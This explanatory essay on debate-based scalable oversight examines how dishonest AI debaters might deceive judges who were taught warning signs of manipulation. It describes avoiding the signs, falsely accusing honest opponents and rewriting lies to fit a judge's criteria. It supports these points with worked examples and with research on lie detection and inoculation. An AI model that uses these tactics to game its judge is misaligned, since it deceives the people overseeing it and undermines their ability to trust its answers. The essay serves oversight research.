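# How adaptive debaters can exploit the warning signs that debate judges are trained to watch for

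## Debate, its judges and the proposal to teach them warning signs

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so the systems learn to use whatever tactics win. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

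Some of the mistakes judges make follow a pattern. A judge may mistake technical language for expertise, or length for thoroughness. One remedy is to teach judges the warning signs of manipulation before they start work. But debaters keep learning after the judges have been taught, so a debater arguing for a wrong answer may learn to avoid the signs, or to accuse an honest opponent of showing them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that teaches judges a set of signs and then trains debaters against those judges, so most of the evidence is indirect.

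### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two debaters, decided by a judge. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. After training, users can skip the argument and take the answer.

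Suppose a judge must decide whether a forty-page lease lets a tenant sublet, but has no time to read it. One debater answers yes and quotes clause 12, which permits subletting with a month's notice. The other answers no, because clause 31 withdraws that permission for flats above a shop, like this one. The first debater replies that clause 31 covers only leases signed before 2019. The judge checks the signature page, sees that the lease was signed in 2021, and rules for the first debater.

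The judge in this example reached a sound verdict on the whole document after reading only a few lines. Irving and colleagues explain how this can happen by describing all the possible points and counterpoints as a huge tree, of which a debate follows a single branch. If each side always plays its strongest move, the result on that branch is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. They support this with complexity theory, though only as an analogy. Working alone, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can solve only problems in the class P. By checking a single adviser's proofs, the judge can also solve problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any game of limited length. The analogy assumes that the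 judge applies the final check correctly.

Training works by self-play, with one model playing both sides, so each improvement on one side makes the other's task harder. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Their design does not require either debater to lie, since both may defend the same answer. Experimenters, however, usually assign one side the wrong answer to see which side wins. "Honest debater" then means the side arguing for the correct answer, and "dishonest debater" the side arguing for a wrong one, regardless of what goes on inside the system.

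Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and no opponent replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern when non-expert people judged AI arguments about science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its members were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate.

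### Why everything rests on the judge

The judge's vote alone determines the debaters' reward, so training strengthens any false argument that reliably wins the vote. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. A debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts may be very hard to beat. They expect little harm if a debate fails by ending in an honest admission that the question is too hard, but warn that "successful lies could be disastrous."

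Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points the bias out, an honest debater can help them reach better verdicts than they would alone. If a judge accepts statements that reinforce a bias, a debater will supply them. There would then be a threshold of judging ability above which debate improves verdicts and below which it makes them worse. Irving and Askell say that this threshold is only an intuition and that they do not know which side of it people are on. The middle region could also be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

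Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues credit the term to Voudouris, Witte and Akata. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on feedback from an AI judge. They think judge hacking is probably the default result unless the rules restrict the players. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, while their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined".

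### What teaching would involve

The original debate proposal already considered improving the judge. Irving and colleagues list several remedies in case people fall below the threshold: take a majority vote, give more weight to better judges, change the instructions, avoid questions that people judge badly, or teach people to judge better.

Irving and Askell compare teaching debate judges to training forecasters. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Their skill came partly from methods that others could learn, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope that "superjudges" can be found or trained in the same way, and they name practice, debiasing, peer review and argument mapping (diagramming an argument's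 structure) as candidate methods. They are optimistic partly because the designers of a debate scheme can choose and train their judges, whereas most social science tries to describe people as they are.

They leave open whether such training works and whether skill learned on one subject carries over to another. The second question matters a great deal because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and teachers can only give judges feedback on questions they can already answer.

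A course in warning signs is a narrow version of this program. A warning sign is a feature of an argument that judges learn to treat as evidence of manipulation. The course would presumably start with a list of these signs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) offers plausible entries. Its debates use four tactics meant to exploit human judges: needless jargon, padding, anchoring (fixing the judge on an early piece of information) and seven fallacies, including the straw man and the false dilemma. Judges would next study worked examples that pair a manipulative passage with a plain one making the same point. They would then practise on debates with known answers and learn after each verdict whether they were right. Bowman's talk slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe a debate scheme that already includes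 this kind of practice. The judge gets feedback on correctness in a training domain, and the AI debaters then train on the judge's confidence.

The course is meant to help judges notice manipulative tactics, since they cannot discount a tactic they miss. When Liu and colleagues asked their participants about bias after the verdict, only 30% identified the side that had used a manipulative tactic, and 11% identified the tactic. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. Such checklists direct attention to the case for an answer, whereas a list of warning signs directs it to the argument's style and form, which a debater can change without changing the answer.

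### The judge learns first

In debate training, developers normally prepare the judge first and then optimise the debaters against it, partly because human time is limited. Irving and colleagues expect to need far more verdicts than people can give, so they propose training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to score most of the debates. That model reflects what the human judges had learned from their course when they gave the verdicts it was trained on. A judge is frozen if developers do not update it while the debaters train.

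A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows how a search for winning moves against a fixed judge can exploit a gap in the rules of a debate. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it got 59.4% of them right. With the judge fixed, two players each claimed a digit, one truly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. A search algorithm with full access to the judge chose their moves. Debate helped a great deal, with the honest player winning on 88.9% of the images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had been scattered across the digits, but successful lies in the debates clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not refute an 8 by pointing at a blank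 spot.

Teaching judges warning signs changes which arguments win, and the debaters then train on the new results, so they can adapt without seeing the list of signs. During training they try many arguments, and reinforcement learning makes the winning ones more likely and the losing ones less likely. If trained judges mark down jargon, false arguments full of jargon lose and become rare. Honest arguments may replace them, as intended, but so may false arguments in plain words if judges still believe them.

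Suppose the tenant in the lease example signed in 2017, so clause 31 applies and forbids subletting. A dishonest debater facing untrained judges might obscure clause 31 with legal Latin. Facing judges who distrust jargon, it can use avoidance, saying in one short, friendly sentence that clause 31 concerns only the shopkeeper. The honest debater must now quote clause 31, which is written in legal prose, and the dishonest debater can respond with a false accusation, telling the judge that its opponent is using legal language to mislead. The accusation exploits the same training, since a judge told to look for jargon will find some. The original proposal even suggests instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes. An adaptive debater is one whose tactics respond to how the judge decides, whether through avoidance or false accusation.

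Irving and Askell write that, once the judge is fixed, the debaters that matter are those who learn either to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. So they ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and warn that in an experiment with debaters picked at random, honesty could win only because nobody had practised lying. They propose training the debaters well before measuring the judges. A before-and-after test of a warning-sign course on a fixed set of transcripts omits this training.

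### Typical opponents and the best available one

The difference can be put in symbols. Let *W*(*h*, *d*) be the probability that the judge picks the honest debater when the honest side plays strategy *h* and the dishonest side plays strategy *d*. An ordinary study estimates the average of *W* over the strategies its dishonest debaters happened to use. Training pushes the dishonest side towards the *d* that makes *W* smallest, while the honest side looks for the *h* that answers it best. The relevant quantity is therefore

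max over *h* of min over *d* of *W*(*h*, *d*),

and for honesty to pay it must be above one half. To take invented numbers, suppose dishonest debaters use ten tactics equally often, and that the best honest play wins 80% of the time against nine of them and 30% against the tenth. A study would report a respectable 75%. A debater trained against that judge would use the tenth tactic every time, and the honest side would win 30%. Real training searches imperfectly and may land somewhere between the two figures, but nothing in the 75% says where.

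Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where this number would enter a real safety argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. It makes four claims:

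- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its policy.
- At such an equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction small.
- The setting is one where so few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends on the judge's quality, and the first determines which opponents the judge must withstand. At equilibrium both debaters play their best responses, so a judge who copes with typical dishonest arguments but fails against the best ones does not support the second claim. Being usually right is not enough either. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that exploit human biases or emotions. They would look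 for such errors with trial debates, but they list three weaknesses in that evidence: results in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, the judges may have unknown biases, and it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable.

The sketch allows for some wrong answers from the judge, but it assumes that each one does as much damage as possible, because nobody can tell in advance where the judge will fail. How much a gap in the judge's training matters therefore depends on how many questions a debater can exploit it on. A blind spot confined to one odd topic might stay within the tolerated error rate, but a general-purpose tactic, such as lying in plain and modest prose, would exceed it because it would work on a large share of questions.

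Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. Existing studies of human judges mostly measure average performance. Carro and colleagues say their own results concern only average-case robustness, because their debaters argued fixed, assigned statements. In his slides, Bowman reports 84% accuracy for human judges of debates between experienced human debaters, and ends by asking whether human judging has important blind spots "that we won't be able to train out".

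## What a learned warning sign does for a judge

A warning sign helps a judge only if dishonest debaters show it more often than honest ones do. The usual measure of how much more often is a likelihood ratio, called here the sign's diagnostic value:

diagnostic value = P(sign | dishonest) / P(sign | honest).

A warning sign's value is the share of dishonest speeches that contain it divided by the share of honest speeches that contain it. By Bayes' rule, a judge who sees the sign should multiply the odds that the speaker is dishonest by this value. A value of 3 turns even odds into three to one. A sign with a value of 1 should leave the judge's odds unchanged, however accurately the judge spots it. Legal jargon in a dispute about a lease might well be such a sign, because an honest debater has to quote the lease too.

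### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a taught sign appears in 60% of dishonest speeches and 20% of honest ones, so its diagnostic value is 3. Each debater shows the sign independently of the other, and the judge always spots it. If only one debater shows it, the judge votes against that debater. Otherwise the judge flips a coin.

| Who shows the sign | Share of debates | How often the judge is right |
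| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the dishonest debater | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | always |
| Only the honest debater | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | never |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | half the time |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | half the time |

The judge's correct verdicts add up to 48% + 6% + 16% = 70%. Without the sign, the same judge would guess at random every time and get 50%.

If *p* is the share of dishonest speeches with the sign and *q* the share of honest ones, the accuracy of this rule is ½ + ½(*p* − *q*). Accuracy therefore depends on the difference between the two shares, while the diagnostic value depends on their ratio, so a sign with a high diagnostic value can still add little accuracy. A sign that appears in 3% of dishonest speeches and 1% of honest ones also has a diagnostic value of 3, but it appears so rarely that the judge would be right in only 51% of debates.

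The coin represents a judge who has no other information, but most judges have read the arguments and formed a view. When only one speaker shows the sign, that speaker is dishonest in 48 cases out of 56, or about 86%. Following the sign in these cases makes a judge more accurate if their own reading of the evidence is right less often than that, and less accurate if it is right more often. Weighing the sign together with the evidence would avoid this loss of accuracy, but it is harder to teach than a rule to follow the sign.

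### Discrimination and response bias

A course that makes judges catch more dishonest speeches may have improved their discrimination (their ability to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones) or changed their response bias (their general readiness to call any argument dishonest). Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate the two. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War.

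Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain the model for people rating headlines, and it carries over to speeches. Each speech leaves the judge with some impression of how dishonest it is. Dishonest speeches leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge calls a speech dishonest when the impression passes a threshold. Calling a dishonest speech dishonest is a hit, and calling an honest speech dishonest is a false alarm. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, and response bias depends on where the threshold lies. If both ranges follow normal curves of equal width, the distance is

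*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve.

In the invented example, the judge marks 60% of dishonest speeches and 20% of honest ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. Suppose a course makes the judge quicker to mark any speech, raising the figures to 80% and 40%. The *d′* is still about 1.1, so the judge is no better at telling the two kinds apart, but a test made up only of dishonest speeches would show a 20-point improvement. The judge also marks twice as many honest speeches as before, and the diagnostic value of a mark has dropped from 3 to 2.

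The more suspicious judge still picks the right winner in 70% of debates, because the difference between the two shares has not changed. A debate judge chooses between two speakers, so extra suspicion that falls equally on both does not alter the choice. It does harm when it falls more on one speaker, or when the judge hears only one speaker, as in consultancy. Training that only raises suspicion would therefore probably be useless to a debate judge. Whether it would also be harmful depends on whom the judge ends up suspecting.

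### How untrained judges respond to rhetorical tactics

The case for a course rests partly on how badly judges do without one, and Liu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. They used 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had found them the most suspicious. Each side laid out some facts, then argued, then rebutted. Four of the debates contained no manipulation. In each of the other 64, an AI model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use anchoring, padding, jargon or a fallacy, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The manipulated side was arguing for the right answer in half of these debates and the wrong answer in the rest. The 369 online participants each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they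 named the culprit.

The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, and none of the four was statistically significant on its own. The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between how often participants chose the first speaker when that speaker used a tactic (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). Participants chose the first speaker even more often, 70.8% of the time, when neither side used a tactic. Only 72 people judged those debates, so the higher rate may be due to chance, but it leaves some doubt about whether the tactics helped both speakers equally.

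Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if the tactic moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for manipulations that had already worked on some AI judge, and jargon or padding in general may have less effect. This filtering makes the study somewhat more relevant to debate training, where debaters also keep the tactics that work. However, filtering with six AI judges is a much weaker search than reinforcement learning against the judge who will give the verdict.

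After voting, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias, and 55.2% said yes in manipulated debates, compared with 48.6% in plain ones. If a judge's sense of bias counts as a warning sign of manipulation, its diagnostic value is 55.2 / 48.6, or about 1.1. In the invented example, suppose a judge noticed the sign only 30% of the time it appeared, which is about as often as these participants could name the manipulated side. The judge would see it in 18% of dishonest speeches and 6% of honest ones, and would be right in 56% of debates instead of 70%. A course could at best recover those 14 percentage points.

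The participants who named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who wants to teach the signs, but it is a correlation. The question came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased, and careful readers may be better at both noticing and ignoring tactics. None of the participants had been taught the signs; their practice round was about the task. Those who said they already knew the tactic in question followed it just as often as those who did not. Experience of judging debates did not help either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

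Naming the manipulated side made almost no difference to accuracy either (52.3% against 51.2%). This is unsurprising, because the study used the tactics for the right answer as often as for the wrong one. Each tactic therefore had a diagnostic value of 1, and a judge who voted against every padded argument would have been right half the time. At best, a judge who recognised the tactic could have ignored it and judged the evidence, which these judges found hard anyway. The study can show that tactics sway people, but not how much a list of signs would improve their verdicts, because that depends on how often dishonest debaters use the tactics when they can choose.

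The kind of evidence judges relied on may have mattered more. Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts in usable English, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 77% of them were right, against 46% of the rest. This is weak support for teaching judges to check evidence, because the gap comes almost entirely from one story. In a mystery about a stolen necklace, the solution depended on the marks that a guest's pointed heels had left in the carpet. Judges who cited physical evidence got it right 85% of the time, while only 25% of the others did, many of them distracted by a colonel with large coat pockets. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%). Only three explanations from the other two stories, which were the hardest, relied on physical evidence. Relying on physical evidence also did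 not protect judges from the tactics, since those who did so sided with the manipulator in 69% of manipulated debates.

### Teaching people to catch liars

Psychologists have spent decades teaching people to recognise liars, and their work is the closest large body of evidence on whether learned warning signs help. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 experiments in which untrained people judged only 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

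Training people to detect deception improves their accuracy a little, mostly on lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained controls. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 on lies and 0.06 on truths, and the change on truths was not significant. When the training taught signs of truthfulness instead, only accuracy on truths improved. People seem to get better at finding whatever they are trained to look for, which in a warning-sign course is lies.

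Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which trained people were 58% accurate and controls 54%. Accuracy on lies rose from 49% to 55%, while accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. Levine reads this as a sign that training mostly makes people cynical, which is a little too harsh. Trained people called 6 points more of the lies dishonest but only 2 points more of the truths, so they became slightly better at telling the two apart as well as more suspicious. Under the voting rule in the invented example, a judge choosing between a liar and a truth-teller would be right 55.5% of the time instead of 53.5%.

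The signs may explain little of even this gain. Levine describes experiments from 2005 that added a placebo course teaching signs unrelated to lying. In the version where the real course worked, people without training scored 50%, people with the placebo 56%, and people with valid signs 58%. Both courses made people call more statements lies. Most of the improvement apparently came from being told to look carefully, but someone who only tested judges before and after training would credit all of it to the list of signs.

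Weak signs are one reason for such small gains. Levine lists the signs that researchers had studied at least ten times by 2003. The two strongest are that liars give fewer details and sound less certain. Liars and truth-tellers differ by only 0.30 standard deviations on each. Under the normal-curve assumption, a cutoff halfway between the two groups' averages would produce a sign present in about 56% of lies and 44% of truths. Its diagnostic value would be about 1.3, far below the 3 in the invented example, and a judge relying on it would be right about 56% of the time. The difference for eye contact, probably the most popular sign, was 0.01 standard deviations.

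A bigger problem for debate is that the signs of lying can change. In the first of the 2005 experiments, the valid course taught four signs that earlier research had linked to lying, and its students did worse than both the placebo group and the people with no training. When the researchers coded the recordings, they found that three of the four signs distinguished lies from truths in the opposite direction from the one taught. Levine thinks this is typical. Within a single study, the best combination of signs classifies about 68% of statements correctly on average, but the signs that work in one study tend to fail in the next. A sign's diagnostic value depends on the particular speakers and statements, so it could change between a debate judge's practice questions and the real ones, even if no debater adapted to the judge's training.

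Hauch and colleagues found that courses about what people say worked better than courses about faces and voices. That gives some reason for hope, since debate judges mostly have words to go on. Courses that relied on feedback had only small effects, so the practice debates in a warning-sign course may also help little, although practice on debates may differ from practice on short statements.

Recognising the signs is also a different skill from detecting lies. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, randomly assigned about 150 older adults to a course on facial signs, a course on verbal signs, or no course. Both courses made people better at recognising the signs they had studied. But the people who took no course improved at detecting lies, while the facial group became less accurate than before, a decline that a test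 of sign recognition would have missed.

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection theory to study how training and experience affect people who judge whether suspects are lying. Neither made people better at telling lies from truth, but both made them more likely to say a suspect was lying. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment in which observers watched taped interviews with suspects in staged crimes. Observers trained in the Reid technique, a widely taught method of police interrogation, were less accurate than untrained ones and more confident. Experienced detectives who later saw the same tapes were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more often mistook truthful suspects for liars.

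### Do inoculation games sharpen judgment or only raise suspicion?

Psychological inoculation, or "prebunking", is a closer match for a warning-sign course than lie-detection training, which mostly deals with nervous people telling stories. It shows people common manipulation techniques so that they will recognise them later. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. The player runs a misinformation campaign and earns followers by using six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing than before. As with the jumpy judge, that result alone doesn't show whether players got better at telling fake headlines from real ones or became more suspicious of all headlines.

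Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using people's ratings of true headlines as well as fake ones. They plotted hits against false alarms at every threshold, which measures how well players tell true headlines from fake ones without assuming which threshold any player uses. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, players did not get better at telling them apart. They rated all news as more likely to be false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports an independent replication with much the same result. Its data could not show whether players believed the posts less or only used the rating scale differently.

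In contrast, the newest reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. It covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total.

Stafford, who had followed the dispute, became somewhat more convinced again that inoculation works, but still had the reservation that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, adding more of them does not cancel it out. Stafford suggests, as a hypothetical example, that the test items might show clearer signs of falsehood than real misinformation does. Stafford also points to a separate study, with its own data, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from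 false.

A study of 1,002 adults in India found that *Bad News* improved discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations, one of the largest effects on record for the game. But all the participants rated one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the apparent gain may have arisen because the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or response bias. Among the people who saw the headlines in the original order, discrimination again did not change significantly, but suspicion rose. With so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or more, so it does not rule out a small gain that a pool of 37,000 people might reveal. Two of the three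 researchers also wrote the critical reanalysis, so much of the evidence on both sides of the dispute comes from people who had already taken a position.

Adding feedback to the game may help. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 participants, in which some people played *Bad News* alone and others also did exercises with feedback. Discrimination improved only in the group with the exercises, by 0.06 standard deviations. Suspicion rose in both groups, but less than half as much in the group with the exercises. The gain in discrimination is tiny, but the results suggest that practice with known answers can at least limit the suspicion that a list of techniques creates.

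Given the size of the pool, inoculation seems more likely than not to improve discrimination somewhat on the headlines that researchers use to test it. But those headlines may make the method look better than it is. In the Indian studies, for example, each set held two true headlines and six fake ones, and the researchers had picked the fakes to illustrate three of the techniques that the game teaches. A player who learned to spot those techniques would do well on such a test because the researchers had given the signs a high diagnostic value. Liu and colleagues gave their signs a value of 1 by spreading their tactics evenly over right and wrong answers. In a real debate, the dishonest debater can lower the value of a sign by leaving it out.

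## How a dishonest debater avoids the taught signs

In the invented example, the taught sign appeared in 60% of dishonest speeches and 20% of honest ones, and a judge who voted against whoever showed it was right in 70% of debates. Suppose the judge keeps this rule, but the dishonest debater learns to leave the sign out and shows it in only 5% of speeches. The honest debater still shows it in 20%, because some honest speeches need it, as when a debater has to quote a lease.

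| Who shows the sign | Share of debates | How often the judge is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the dishonest debater | 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% | always |
| Only the honest debater | 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% | never |
| Both | 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% | half the time |
| Neither | 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% | half the time |

The judge now reaches the correct verdict in 4% + 0.5% + 38% = 42.5% of debates, which is worse than tossing a coin. The sign's diagnostic value has dropped from 3 to 0.25, so honest debaters now show it more often than dishonest ones. When only one debater shows it, that debater is the honest one in 19 cases out of 23.

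A judge who spotted the change could reverse the rule and vote for whoever shows the sign. This would be right 57.5% of the time until the dishonest debater put the sign into every speech, and 10% of the time after that. A judge who ignores the sign is right 50% of the time whatever the debaters do, the same as before the course. If the honest debater could drop the sign too, the rates at which both debaters show it would fall towards zero and accuracy would also return to 50%. The judge would have lost a clue, but if the sign was a tactic that misleads people, the debates would at least contain less of it.

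### Avoidance without a plan

A debater can learn to avoid the taught signs without knowing about the course, and the invented example shows how quickly training could remove one. Under the judge's rule, and against an honest opponent who shows the sign 20% of the time, a dishonest speech wins 10% of debates if it contains the sign and 60% if it doesn't. Suppose developers train each new version of the dishonest debater to imitate the previous version's winning speeches, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the first batch, 60% of the dishonest speeches contain the sign, so speeches that contain it and win make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the batch, while speeches that lack it and win make up 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The sign therefore appears in 6 of every 30 winning speeches, or 20% of the speeches the next version learns from. After one more round, the figure falls to 4%.

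Real training is slower and noisier, but it pushes in the same direction. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. They argue that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

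### Dropping the sign

The simplest way to avoid a sign is to leave it out and change nothing else, which means losing whatever persuasive force it had. Under the judge's strict rule, the dishonest debater loses 50 percentage points for showing the sign, while the tactics that Liu and colleagues tested gained their users 8.6 points with untrained judges. If those figures are roughly comparable, the debater does better to drop the tactic when the judge would notice it at least about 17% of the time.

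To drop a sign, a debater needs some information about what the particular judge penalises. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested how much that information matters, using 243 true and 262 invented stories about events in people's lives. People who rated the stories' truthfulness directly did no better than chance. Others rated only how detailed each story was, so a lack of detail served as the warning sign. In a random pair of one true and one invented story, picking the one rated more detailed as the true one would have been right about 58% of the time.

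The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the invented stories for a particular judge. For human judges, they told the model that readers would take detail as evidence of truth. For a simple computer classifier, they gave the model the ten word patterns that most affected the classifier's output, along with the classifier's score for each story.

| Judge | Original lies | Lies rewritten for people | Lies rewritten for the classifier |
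| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People rating detail (random pairs ranked correctly) | 58% | 50% | 61% |
| Classifier (stories classified correctly) | 64% | 63% | 51% |

Each rewrite fooled the judge it targeted but barely changed the other judge's accuracy. In debate training, the judge's verdicts automatically give the debater the information it needs to match a rewrite to the judge.

The rewritten lies also lost little content. A separate group of people thought they followed from a summary of the event as realistically as the original lies had. The versions aimed at human readers were still about a third shorter than the true stories, so they seemed detailed without being long. However, nobody rewrote the true stories, so the experiment does not show what would happen if honest speakers adapted too.

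A dishonest debater doesn't always need to know about the specific judge. In an earlier round, the researchers asked a model only to make the lies appear truthful to humans. People who judged truthfulness directly then rated the lies as slightly more truthful than the truths. These judges had no reliable sign to look for, so a general effort to sound honest was enough to mislead them.

### Liars who learn the judge's criteria

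A debater can also replace a penalised feature with one that the judge trusts. To test whether people can do this, psychologists have told liars what an assessor will look for. Their experiments use Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), a list of 19 features that its designers expect to be more common in true accounts than in invented ones. Examples are reported conversation, unexpected complications and unprompted corrections. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues note in *Verbal Lie Detection* (2022) that criminal courts in Canada and several Western European countries accept assessments based partly on this list in cases of alleged sexual abuse.

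In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) divided 45 people into three groups. One group watched a videotaped event and described it truthfully. The other two had not seen the tape and pretended they had, working from an outline of the event. One of these two groups also learned the criteria that the method uses to assess truthfulness. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A statistical analysis of the total scores could not distinguish informed liars from truth tellers, and a British expert in the method judged most of the informed liars truthful.

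Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2002), in *Will the truth come out?*, found a similar result with children and undergraduates who told the truth or lied about someone wiping a blackboard. Truth tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars did not know the scoring criteria.

In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues repeated their blackboard experiment with 180 people aged six and over. Truth tellers played a board game with an experimenter while a stranger came in and wiped formulas off the board. Liars heard that the experimenter had wiped the board, and had to pretend that the game and the stranger were real. Everyone could win money or a present by being believed. Half of each group were advised only to give plenty of detail. The rest also rehearsed their story and had a short lesson in the criteria, where they learned, for example, to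 report what people said, to admit forgetting small things and, if they were lying, to invent a mishap such as dropping some of the game pieces.

With light coaching, truth tellers scored 6.50 out of 15 and liars 5.80, a small but significant difference. With heavy coaching, the difference was no longer significant. But a direct test of whether coaching had changed the gap was not significant either, so the evidence that it did is weaker than it sounds. Truth tellers were coached too, so the comparison is closer to a debate in which both sides adapt. The lesson raised scores in every age group except the six- to eight-year-olds, who had learned only three of the criteria.

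The three experiments support the same conclusion, but they come from overlapping teams and two of them share a design. They also concern signs that truth tellers show more often than liars. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* distinguishes these from signs that liars show more often, and classes all 19 criteria as signs of truth. A coached liar therefore had to invent extra material, whereas a debater who wants to avoid jargon or padding only has to leave them out, which is probably easier.

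### Looking cooperative

Debaters have found substitutes like this on their own. Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. In the consultancy version, the consultant had read the story and defended the wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants, mostly university debaters, served as both experts and judges, and the researchers held regular sessions to discuss incorrect verdicts.

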